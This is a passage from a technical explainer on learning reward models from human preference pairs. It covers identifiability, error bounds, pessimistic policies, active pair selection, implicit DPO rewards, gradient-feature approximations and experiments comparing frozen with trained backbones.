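The zero at the bottom right means that the weight on length is undetermined, and more pairs of the same kind won't change that. The developer has removed the raters' bias from the data along with all other information about length. If reinforcement learning later produces answers of very different lengths, the reward model will score them with a weight that no rater influenced.

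The undetermined direction needn't line up with a single feature. Suppose instead that each additional correct fact always takes another hundred words, so that the differences are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Both features now vary, but

Σ = ( 2 2 ; 2 2 ),

and vᵀΣv is zero for v = (1, −1). The choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. With the true weights (0.8, −0.5) the sum is 0.3, and the weights (−0.5, 0.8) have the same sum. A reward model with those weights would predict every comparison as well as the true one while rewarding length and penalising correct facts. A policy trained on it would learn to write long answers with no facts in them.

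With fewer pairs than features, some directions always remain undetermined. A thousand pairs and 4,096 features leave at least 3,096 dimensions in which w can change without affecting the fit. Theorists usually rule this out by assumption. Latham and Moharrami assume that the difference covariance for infinite data has no zero directions, and they note that the covariance of a finite dataset may still have some. Zhu and colleagues and Das and colleagues require the weights to add up to zero. That is enough when every response has its own indicator feature and the comparisons link all the responses, because the only undetermined direction is then a constant added to all the weights. For general features, this requirement can exclude the true weights, as it would if they were 0.8 and −0.5. It can also fail to remove the ambiguity, because moving the weights along an undetermined direction such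 as (1, −1) doesn't change their sum.

### How fast the estimate improves

Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. Zhu and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where d is the number of features and C doesn't depend on n. Four times as many pairs halve the error, and the number of pairs has to be large compared with the number of features.

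The norm on the left is ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu), which is the root mean square of u·z over the pairs in the data. The bound therefore limits the typical error in the predicted reward gap for the pairs that people compared. It doesn't limit the length of ŵ − w*, and an error in an undetermined direction doesn't count at all. (If Σ has zero directions, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, which makes such errors count slightly, and add a matching term to the bound.)

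C grows as the logistic curve flattens, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome gives little information about the exact reward gap. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, and the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest slope that the limits on features and weights allow.

To predict the reward gap for a new pair with feature difference u, we can combine the bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

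|u·(ŵ − w*)| ≤ √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) · ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ.

The first factor measures how unfamiliar u is. Suppose the mean squared difference between the compared responses is 1 along one principal direction of Σ and 0.01 along another. For a step of the same size, the bound is ten times larger along the second direction, and reducing it to the same level would take a hundred times as many pairs. Latham and Moharrami similarly point out that guarantees can be weak for data sampled from a language model, even if the model gives every response a positive probability, because the responses rarely differ in some direction.

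### Why the highest fitted reward can be a mistake

Reinforcement learning favours responses with a high fitted reward, and the fit may be worst on those very responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, no matter how many pairs are collected.

A smaller example of our own shows how this can happen. One prompt has three possible responses with these features and true rewards, so that w* = (1, −1):

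| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | −1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and only one is between C and B. C wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If it does, no other comparison limits C's estimated reward, so fitting raises C's weight as far as the limit on the length of w allows. With a limit of 5, the estimate for large n is about (1, 4.9). The policy then chooses C, the worst response, which has a reward 2 lower than A's. The expected loss is about 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

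The error bound still holds here. C's weight is off by 5.9, but only one pair in n involves C, so that error contributes just 5.9/√n to the norm.

A pessimistic estimate avoids the mistake. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose first forms a confidence set, which contains all the weight vectors that satisfy the error bound around ŵ. It then scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any vector in the set would give it. For a response whose features differ from a reference vector by u, this works out as

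u·ŵ − β √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where β is the size of the error bound and shrinks like 1/√n. If we use B as the reference, the square root is close to 1 for A, so A's penalty disappears as the data grow. For C the square root is √n, which exactly offsets the shrinking β. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, C's pessimistic score is at most its true reward of −1, and with enough data the policy chooses A.

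The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times the error bound times √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u is the average feature vector of the best policy, measured from the reference. If that last factor stays bounded, the loss shrinks like 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Because the bound depends on u, the data have to cover the best policy, but they needn't cover every bad one. If C had been the best response, a single comparison would not have been enough for the pessimistic policy to choose it.

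The reference vector is needed because features shared by two responses cancel when the responses are compared. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). They always differ by (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight. Either response's reward would look extremely uncertain if it were estimated from the raw features, even though the first weight doesn't affect which response scores higher. Subtracting the features of one response from both removes the shared entry and the misleading uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

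The method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network instead of a linear function. Zhu and colleagues regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving the policy away from the original model as a related form of pessimism. The penalty is a rough substitute because it measures how improbable a response is under the original model, while the theory requires a measure of how little information the comparisons provide about the response's features.

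### Choosing which pairs to label

If the difference covariance determines what we can learn, we should choose pairs that improve it. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair with the largest √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), which is the pair whose feature difference z the earlier pairs covered worst. The calculation uses only the features, so we can do it before paying for labels.

Das and colleagues show what can go wrong without such a choice, using an example with N prompts and two responses to each. For all but one prompt, the feature difference between the better and worse responses is (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, it is (−½, √3/2). The true weight vector w points halfway between these two directions, so the reward gap is the same for every prompt. A learner that draws T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N, will probably not draw the remaining prompt. It then estimates that w points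 along (1, 0) and ranks that prompt's responses incorrectly. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the mistake lowers the reward by 9.2 units.

Das and colleagues measure a policy by its worst prompt, so this result applies only to that prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. Random sampling is a serious problem when rare prompts matter a great deal, as they might for safety, but a much smaller one when only average quality matters.

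Active Preference Optimization picks the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty, collects a label, refits the weights and repeats. In the example, it would select the odd prompt by its second comparison. The loss on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The theoretical version also gives less weight to past comparisons with nearly certain outcomes. A practical version drops that adjustment to save computation and picks pairs in batches.

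In their first experiment, Das and colleagues trained a reward model based on GPT-2 to recognise positive film reviews, using a pool of 5,000 preference pairs. The model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen actively, than on 40% chosen at random. In a second experiment, with dialogue data and the Gemma-2b model, the policy trained with active selection beat the one trained with random selection 60% of the time. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences in the first experiment and another reward model judged the outputs in the second, so neither result involved new human judgments. Das and colleagues also filled more than half of the second training set with pairs whose rewards were close, where they expected random selection to do badly.

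When all the candidate pairs are available in advance, choosing which ones to label is a problem in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. A D-optimal design divides the labels among the candidates to maximise the determinant of Σ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, by a 1960 theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is then at most d for every candidate. With two candidates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the D-optimal design gives each half of the labels, and zᵀΣ⁻¹z is 2 for both. If one candidate gets only 1% of the labels, its value is 100. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) bases a design for preference data on the same theorem, and *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies experimental design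 to learning one user's reward from choices among several options.

A design that treats all errors in the reward gap alike can waste labels, because a rough estimate is enough to find the winner when the gap is large. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward gap, so that more labels go to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. The true gaps are unknown at the start, so the algorithm has to estimate them as it goes.

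All of this advice depends on the quality of the features. If two responses differ only in something that φ omits, such as whether a quotation is genuine, then z = 0 and the calculated uncertainty is zero, so an active learner will never select that pair. A random sample would include some such pairs, and if raters consistently favoured the genuine quotation, the developers would see that φ was missing something.

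More comparisons don't correct inaccurate features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer some of its features, such as a user's hidden goals, from an imperfect model. With n comparisons, the error bound has a statistical term that shrinks like 1/√n and further terms that depend on how inaccurate the inferred features are, which more comparisons don't reduce. Latham and Moharrami warn that when the true reward is not linear in the chosen features, the resulting error may not disappear with more data.

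### Comparing answers to different prompts

If people compare answers to two different prompts, b(x) no longer cancels. The difference vector is then φ(x₁, y₁) − φ(x₂, y₂), which keeps features of the prompt such as its difficulty. Zhu and colleagues remark in a footnote that their results extend easily to such comparisons, while Das and colleagues allow only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

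In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that comparing answers to different prompts is better on average than comparing answers to the same prompt. They assume that raters make fewer mistakes when the reward gap is larger. If the answers to a prompt have normally distributed rewards, the share of correct labels depends on how much those rewards vary and how discerning the raters are. In one case, 67.5% of the labels are correct, rising to 84.3% when the variance is ten times larger. Answers to different prompts have larger reward gaps on average because the prompts have different average rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked reward distributions, labels across prompts are on average at least as accurate as labels within a prompt.

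The argument assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap between the two rewards. But comparing a poem with tax advice may be harder than comparing two poems with the same reward gap, because the rater loses the common standard that makes comparing easier than scoring.

Accurate labels can be uninformative. Suppose every answer to one prompt has a reward near 5 and every answer to another has a reward near 0. Raters comparing answers across the two prompts will almost always prefer the answer to the first, so nearly all the labels will be correct, but they will be of very little use for finding the best answer to either prompt. Sun and colleagues want a reward model that ranks all prompt–response pairs correctly in a single order, though a chatbot answering a given prompt needs only the correct order of the answers to that prompt.

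Comparisons across prompts seem most useful when a developer needs scores with a common zero point, or when a model's answers to the same prompt are so alike that their feature differences are tiny. The developer has to decide what raters should judge. A rater who prefers a perfect answer to an easy question over a partial answer to a hard one may be judging the quality of the answer or the value of having it, and b(x) will differ between the two. RPO, which Sun and colleagues discuss as related work, stays closer to ordinary practice by comparing answers to identical or similar questions.

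### Checking a policy against the pairs

Before trusting a fitted reward, a developer can check whether the policy's outputs vary in directions that the preference pairs did not. For each prompt in a sample, the developer takes one response from the policy and one from the original model, subtracts their feature vectors to get u, and computes uᵀΣ⁻¹u. If Σ has eigenvalues at or near zero, the developer first adds a small multiple of the identity to it.

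The average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the preference pairs used to compute Σ serves as a baseline. If Σ is invertible, this average is exactly d, the number of features. In the example with responses A, B and C and 1,000 comparisons, the value is about 1 for A against B and 1,000 for C against B, and the average over the data is 2. A policy that always chose C would have a value of 1,000, far enough above the baseline to be a clear warning. When there aren't many more pairs than features, held-out pairs give a fairer baseline, because Σ fits the pairs used to compute it too closely.

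A high value means the comparisons barely constrain the fitted reward in that direction, though the reward may happen to be right. The most direct remedy is for people to label some of the pairs with the highest values. A low value is reassuring only about the features in φ, since the calculation can't detect differences that they leave out. Developers also need to repeat the check during reinforcement learning, because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that score highly under ŵ, even if the score comes from the part of ŵ that no comparison determined.

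## When training changes the features

The error bounds and coverage checks for linear rewards treat the feature map φ as fixed. Ordinary training updates the backbone together with the head, so after t steps the reward is

r_t(x, y) = w_t·φ_t(x, y).

The architecture makes this reward linear in the backbone's output at every step, whatever people prefer. So the reward gap for a pair is w_t·z_t, where z_t is the feature difference that the current backbone produces.

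A reward model can be linear in its features without those features staying fixed, and ordinary training changes them. The same preference pair then has a different feature difference for each state of the backbone, so a weight vector from the end of training shouldn't be applied to difference vectors computed at the start.

The loss also stops being convex. Suppose a reward model computes one feature, equal to a times the number of correct facts in a response, and its head multiplies that feature by w. If the preferred response in a pair has two more correct facts, the settings w = a = 1 and w = a = −1 both give a reward gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Halfway between them, at w = a = 0, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

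### Why linearity alone is an empty assumption

Every reward function is linear in some feature, because any reward r*(x, y) can itself be used as a single feature φ(x, y) = r*(x, y) with weight 1. Less extreme choices also work. For example, a reward that peaks at 300 words can be linear in the squared distance from 300 words.

Assuming that reward is linear in the features restricts the reward only if the choice of features doesn't depend on the preference labels. For example, if we choose the number of correct facts and length as the features in advance, the reward can't peak at an intermediate length. But a large enough backbone trained on the labels can learn to compute the reward itself as one of its features. A linear head will then fit well even if the preferences were not linear in anything the original language model computed.

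Latham and Moharrami accept a nonlinear feature map, such as a frozen neural network, as long as it is fixed and known. But they warn that fitting a linear head doesn't prove linear realizability, the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. They add that the error bound for the weights doesn't automatically apply when the head and backbone are trained together.

The bound can fail when the backbone memorises the raters' choices. Suppose raters flip a coin for each of 10,000 pairs, so every response has the same true reward. A large backbone memorises the results and computes one feature, which is 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one. The true reward is linear in this feature, with a weight of 0, and Bradley–Terry holds. With one feature and 10,000 pairs, the bound would put the estimated weight close to 0. But every feature difference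 is 1, so maximum likelihood makes the weight as large as the limit on its length allows. The proof of the bound relies on the randomness in people's choices averaging out over the pairs, which doesn't happen here because the backbone computed the feature from those choices.

A developer can restore the independence by training the backbone on half of the pairs, freezing it, and training a new head on the other half. The features then no longer depend on the labels that determine the head, so the bound applies again if the true reward is linear in those features. In the coin-flip example, the memorised feature would not help predict the labels in the second half, so its weight would be near 0.

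Like Yao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT could train φ, but they fix it "for simplicity of theoretical analysis".

### Many feature maps give the same rewards

Even a fixed feature map is not unique. If A is an invertible matrix, we can replace φ with Aφ and w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, and every reward stays the same:

( (Aᵀ)⁻¹w )·( Aφ ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w·φ.

Take the reward 0.8 × facts − 0.5 × length, with length in hundreds of words. Now replace the first feature with "facts minus twice the length", which measures how far a response exceeds two facts per hundred words. The same reward is

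0.8 × (facts − 2 × length) + 1.1 × length.

The weight on length has changed from −0.5 to +1.1, although the reward model still gives the longer of two responses a lower score when both contain the same number of facts. The sign of a weight depends on which other features are in the list. The same applies to the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, so a large weight on the 17th has no meaning by itself.

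The choice of A doesn't affect reward gaps or zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which measures how unfamiliar a feature difference is. It does affect the length of w and the inner products between feature vectors. This matters because gradient descent uses those inner products.

### How one comparison changes other rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how training on one preference pair changes the reward of some other response. They begin with a frozen backbone. For a pair with feature difference z, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −gz, where g is the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. A gradient step with learning rate α therefore adds αgz to the weights. The reward of a response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

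Δr(x̄, ȳ) = αg φ(x̄, ȳ)·z.

With weights (0.8, −0.5) and z = (2, −1), g is 0.11. If α is 0.1, the step adds about (0.022, −0.011) to the weights. The reward of a response with three facts in 100 words rises by 0.055, and the reward of a response with one fact in 400 words falls by 0.022.

The words of the new response affect this change in reward only through its feature vector. If the backbone gives two responses the same vector, their rewards change by the same amount, even if the responses share no words. Since there is evidence that hidden states encode meaning, Razin and colleagues expect a linear head to generalise to new wordings.

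The formula also shows why the choice of features affects learning. If the weights start at zero, training on the pair above makes them proportional to (2, −1), so another hundred words lowers the reward half as much as another correct fact raises it. If we measure length in thousands of words, the difference becomes (2, −0.1), and another hundred words lowers the reward only 1/200 as much as a fact raises it. Both feature maps can represent the same rewards, but gradient descent learns a different reward with each.

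If the backbone trains too, the change gains a second term. Write ∇r for the gradient of the reward with respect to the backbone's parameters. For a small learning rate,

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ αg [ φ(x̄, ȳ)·z + ∇r(x̄, ȳ)·( ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ) ].

Razin and colleagues mention such extra terms in a footnote and call them less interpretable because they depend on the backbone's architecture. The inner product in the second term runs over all the backbone's parameters, so a comparison can change the reward of a response whose feature vector is perpendicular to z. The term is zero if the head starts at zero, but in general it need not be small. Doubling the head's weights doubles every ∇r, which quadruples the term.

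### The max-margin limit

When some weight vector satisfies every comparison, the weights keep growing during training, but their direction settles down. With frozen features, by a 2018 theorem of Daniel Soudry and others, gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin solution u*, which is the shortest vector u that satisfies

u·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i.

This direction makes the smallest reward gap in the data as large as possible. It points from zero to the closest point in the convex hull of the feature differences, which is the point p in the proof of Gordan's theorem. For the compatible differences (2, −1) and (−1, −2), that point is their midpoint, (0.5, −1.5). Gradient descent therefore makes the fitted weights approach the direction (1, −3), even though the weights (0.8, −0.5), which penalize length much less, also satisfy both comparisons.

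Razin and colleagues use this limit to predict how a linear head ranks new responses. If a frozen-feature model can fit the training pairs perfectly, then after enough training it correctly ranks every new pair that u* ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the feature map.

### Implicit rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength η for moving away from the original model π₀. Solving that formula for the reward gives

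r(x, y) = η log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + η log Z(x).

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. The remaining term is an implicit reward, which is high for responses to which the trained model π assigns a higher probability than π₀ does. DPO puts the gap in implicit rewards into the usual logistic loss and adjusts the language model to reduce that loss.

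This reward does not come from applying a linear head to a single vector. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each of these depends on the hidden state before the token and on the output layer, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary.

The single-token case is simple enough to write out. Let h(x) be the hidden state after the prompt, and let v(y) be the change in token y's row since training began. With a frozen backbone, the reward gap is

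η ( v(y⁺) − v(y⁻) )·h(x).

This is again logistic regression on feature differences, but the feature map gives each token its own block of features, so even tokens with similar meanings, such as "yes" and "certainly", share none. The difference vector contains ηh(x) in the preferred token's block, −ηh(x) in the rejected token's block, and zeros everywhere else.

If "certainly" and "nope" never appear in the training pairs, all the feature differences are zero in those tokens' blocks, so gradient descent leaves their rows unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model then gives two unseen tokens equal rewards throughout training, so its accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%, counting ties as half correct.

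For longer responses, the change in an implicit reward is a sum over pairs of token positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term multiplies the inner product of two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens. Suppose that in both contexts the language model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 40% each and some third token 20%. If the preferred training response has "yes" in that position, the coefficient is 0.56 for a new response that also has "yes" and −0.44 for one that has "certainly". Training can therefore lower a response's reward because it uses different words to say the same thing as the preferred response.

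### The paraphrase experiment

Razin and colleagues tested this with 120 prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". The agreeing response was always preferred. They trained linear-head and implicit reward models on 80 of the prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

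Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the linear-head models had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models had 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models ranked disagreement above agreement almost every time the wording changed. The single-token theorem predicts only that they would learn nothing about unseen words. The negative coefficients for longer responses fit the reversal better.

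The researchers also trained both kinds of model on ordinary preference data. UltraFeedback is a collection of chat responses with AI-generated preferences, and RewardMATH consists of solutions to maths problems. These are average accuracies over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
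| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear-head models lost almost nine points of accuracy when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Their hidden states evidently encode wording and language as well as meaning. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points more accurate than the linear-head models on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

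Implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out one popular explanation for their weakness, that they have to learn both. One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised these cycles with 99.3% accuracy but never managed to produce one.

### How far the frozen analysis carries over

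All of these experiments trained the backbone, while the theory assumes it is frozen. Razin and colleagues give two reasons to think the analysis still applies. First, the results match its predictions, so the extra terms from training the backbone don't seem to cancel the effects described by the formula for a frozen one. Second, they computed the max-margin solution u* from the hidden states of the original language models, before any reward training. It correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% for the others.

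The second reason is more direct because it uses features that no preference label had influenced. But agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart. The frozen features predicted an accuracy close to 1 and the trained models achieved 1, so a moderate effect of the backbone could not show up. The UltraFeedback experiments are harder, but they compare linear-head models with implicit ones, and the gap between the two could follow the theory even if training changed the features considerably.

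Training was also short. The UltraFeedback models trained on 2,000 pairs five times, in about 300 updates with a learning rate of one millionth. The results held at learning rates half as large and five times as large, but a long run on hundreds of thousands of pairs gives the features more time to change. The tests support using the frozen formula to explain why a linear head handles new wording better, but not to calculate the scores a fully trained reward model will give.

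### Gradients as fixed features

A different approximation lets the backbone move and still has fixed features. Let θ now stand for all the parameters, in the head and the backbone together. The gradient of the reward with respect to the head's weights is φ itself, so the two terms in the formula for a trained backbone combine into one inner product of full gradients:

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ αg ∇r(x̄, ȳ)·( ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ).

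The gradients have taken the place of the features. They change during training as well, but if the parameters stay close to their starting values θ₀, we can use the gradients at the start throughout:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ₀(x, y) + ψ(x, y)·(θ − θ₀), where ψ(x, y) = ∇r_θ₀(x, y).

The new feature map ψ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the model's parameters, and the weight vector is the change in each parameter during training. Each pair contributes the difference ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻), plus a constant for the reward gap before training. The inner products of the gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which researchers introduced in 2018 to study extremely wide networks.

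The language model determines ψ before it is trained on any preferences, so linearity in ψ is a substantive assumption. But it helps little statistically, because a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion features, far more than the number of preference pairs in any dataset. The Zhu et al. bound gives no useful guarantee in that case.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) applies this approximation to DPO. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so the implicit reward is zero for every response. The constant in the approximation therefore disappears, and DPO becomes logistic regression on differences of log-probability gradients. If some parameter change satisfies every comparison, training again approaches a max-margin direction.

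In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they found that over 90% of the entries in a typical difference vector were close to zero. For the gradient of the preferred response alone, 4% to 20% of the entries were close to zero. They think this happens because the two responses often share tokens, especially at the beginning, and the gradients for those tokens cancel. They expect the effect to weaken or vanish if the responses have nothing in common.

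In the max-margin limit, only the pairs with the smallest reward gap determine the direction. Sasaki and Sato looked for this effect by summing g for each pair over training. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total after one pass through the data and 44% to 52% after three. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of the linear approximation, because the logistic loss concentrates training on difficult pairs whether or not the features are fixed. In real data, the pairs that stay difficult longest probably include many mislabeled ones.

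### When the linear approximation is accurate

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) separate two conditions. The change in the network's output must be close to linear in the change in its parameters, and the gradients must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. They prove that both hold for very wide networks if the original model already nearly solves the task, meaning that the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output before fine-tuning approaches zero as the network gets wider.

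An ordinary reward model starts with a new head with random weights, and Malladi and colleagues point out that such a head doesn't meet this requirement. DPO doesn't meet it either. Its reward gaps all start at zero, so g is ½ for every pair, however good the language model is. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the approximation may still be accurate in both cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

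Malladi and colleagues tested the approximation on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. They phrased each task as a blank for the model to fill in and gave it 16 or 64 examples of each class. They chose the thresholds for both conditions by hand. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from real training, and the kernel could change by a relative distance of up to 2, which is a loose limit. Training consistently met both conditions on 8 of the 14 tasks. On some tasks, including one about whether short phrases are positive or negative, the kernel stayed within the limit but the linear approximation usually recovered less than half of the improvement.

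When the model filled in a blank, a classifier built on the fixed gradients came within 3 points of real training on some tasks. When the model used a separate classification head instead, the gap on such tasks grew to as much as 16 points, even though the researchers had first fitted the head with the rest of the network frozen. A reward model resembles the version with a separate head.

The optimiser matters too. Most language model training uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. According to Malladi and colleagues, early in training this is close to keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. For a pair with z = (2, −1), the weights then move in the direction (1, −1). Razin and colleagues derived their formula for plain gradient descent but trained their models with Adam, so it is an approximation even for a frozen backbone. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result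 that no fixed kernel describes Adam in general when each update uses many examples.

There is less evidence for preference training on large models. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the tangent kernel in DPO can change from step to step, and Sasaki and Sato say that their approximation isn't guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model. A developer can measure the error directly by adapting Malladi and colleagues' test. After training, the developer multiplies the actual change in the parameters by the initial gradients to predict the reward gaps on held-out pairs, then compares these predictions with the trained model's actual gaps. If they don't match, fixed gradient features don't explain what the model learned, even though its last layer is still linear.

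## Frozen and trained features compared

Freezing the backbone keeps each preference pair's feature difference fixed throughout training, as the linear theory assumes. However, it may make the reward model less accurate. The frozen features may lack information that would help predict people's choices, or they may contain it in a form that a weighted sum can't use, as when raters prefer a medium value of some feature to both extremes.

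### Separating the two costs

Measuring how much accuracy is lost to linearity and how much to freezing requires three reward models: a linear head on frozen features, a flexible nonlinear head on the same frozen features, and a trained backbone. If they rank 62%, 65% and 70% of held-out pairs correctly, linearity accounts for 3 points of the loss and freezing for 5. A study that compares only the first and third models measures the combined loss, because training the backbone can change the features until a linear head is enough.

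A nonlinear head computes r(x, y) = h(φ(x, y)) for some curved function h, so the reward gap no longer depends only on the feature difference.

Freezing the features also has a statistical advantage, since there is less to learn. For a linear reward on fixed features, the squared error in the reward gaps is proportional to d/n, for d features and n pairs. Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the weights are nonzero, the best achievable error is proportional to k log(d/k)/n. With 2,048 features and 8,000 pairs, d/n is 0.26, while k log(d/k)/n is 0.02 if only 50 weights are nonzero. Under certain conditions on the covariance of the feature differences, fitting with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights comes close to that rate.

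The number of weights that matter depends on how the backbone arranges its features, since an equivalent feature map can turn 50 nonzero weights into 2,048.

### Gemma with 8,000 to 400,000 pairs

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared frozen and trained versions of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. For the trained version, they used LoRA, which learns small corrections to the backbone's weight matrices instead of changing every weight.

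They also trained a regularised version, which keeps the original language-model head next to the reward head. Its loss is

(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_text is low if the model still gives the preferred response a high probability as text. With α at 0.01, this term discourages changes that would damage the backbone's ability to write.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly. HHH-Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers. Both differ from the training data.

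| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen | Trained | Trained and regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
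| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model did worse than the trained model on data like its training data, better on HHH-Alignment and about as well on MT-Bench. With 40,000 or more, the trained model did better in every comparison. The frozen model's one clear lead, on HHH-Alignment, is weak evidence because that benchmark has only 221 pairs, so 3.7 points is about eight pairs.

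The frozen model hardly improved with fifty times as much data, going from 62.2% to 63.8% on Unified-Feedback. Random error in the weights shrinks as data accumulate, so most of the remaining error probably came from a limit on what the head could get out of those features. The learning rate is a less likely explanation. Yang and colleagues used the same small value for every model, and a new head can need a larger one, but the run with 400,000 pairs also took fifty times as many steps, which should have given a slow head enough time to train.

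It is unclear how much of the loss comes from linearity, because Yang and colleagues describe the frozen model's head as nonlinear in their account of the experiment but list linear heads for all the baselines in their appendix. If the head was nonlinear, the 8.3-point gap at 400,000 pairs comes from freezing alone.

### Feature distortion

Yang and colleagues attribute the result on HHH-Alignment to feature distortion, an idea from a 2022 paper by Ananya Kumar and others about image classifiers. A new reward head starts with random weights. Gradients reach the backbone through that head, so early in training they push the features in directions mostly unrelated to what people want. The backbone and the head then adapt to each other on the training data, but features that the training data rarely activate don't adapt with them.

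A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a pretrained backbone computes one feature,

a₁ × (correct facts) + a₂ × (working functions),

with a₁ = a₂ = 1, so that it measures correctness in both prose and code. The head multiplies the feature by w, which happens to start at −2. All the training pairs are prose, and raters prefer the response with more correct facts. To agree with them, the model has to make w·a₁ positive.

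If the backbone is frozen, training can change only w. It raises w above zero, and the reward model then scores working code higher too, although its training data contained none.

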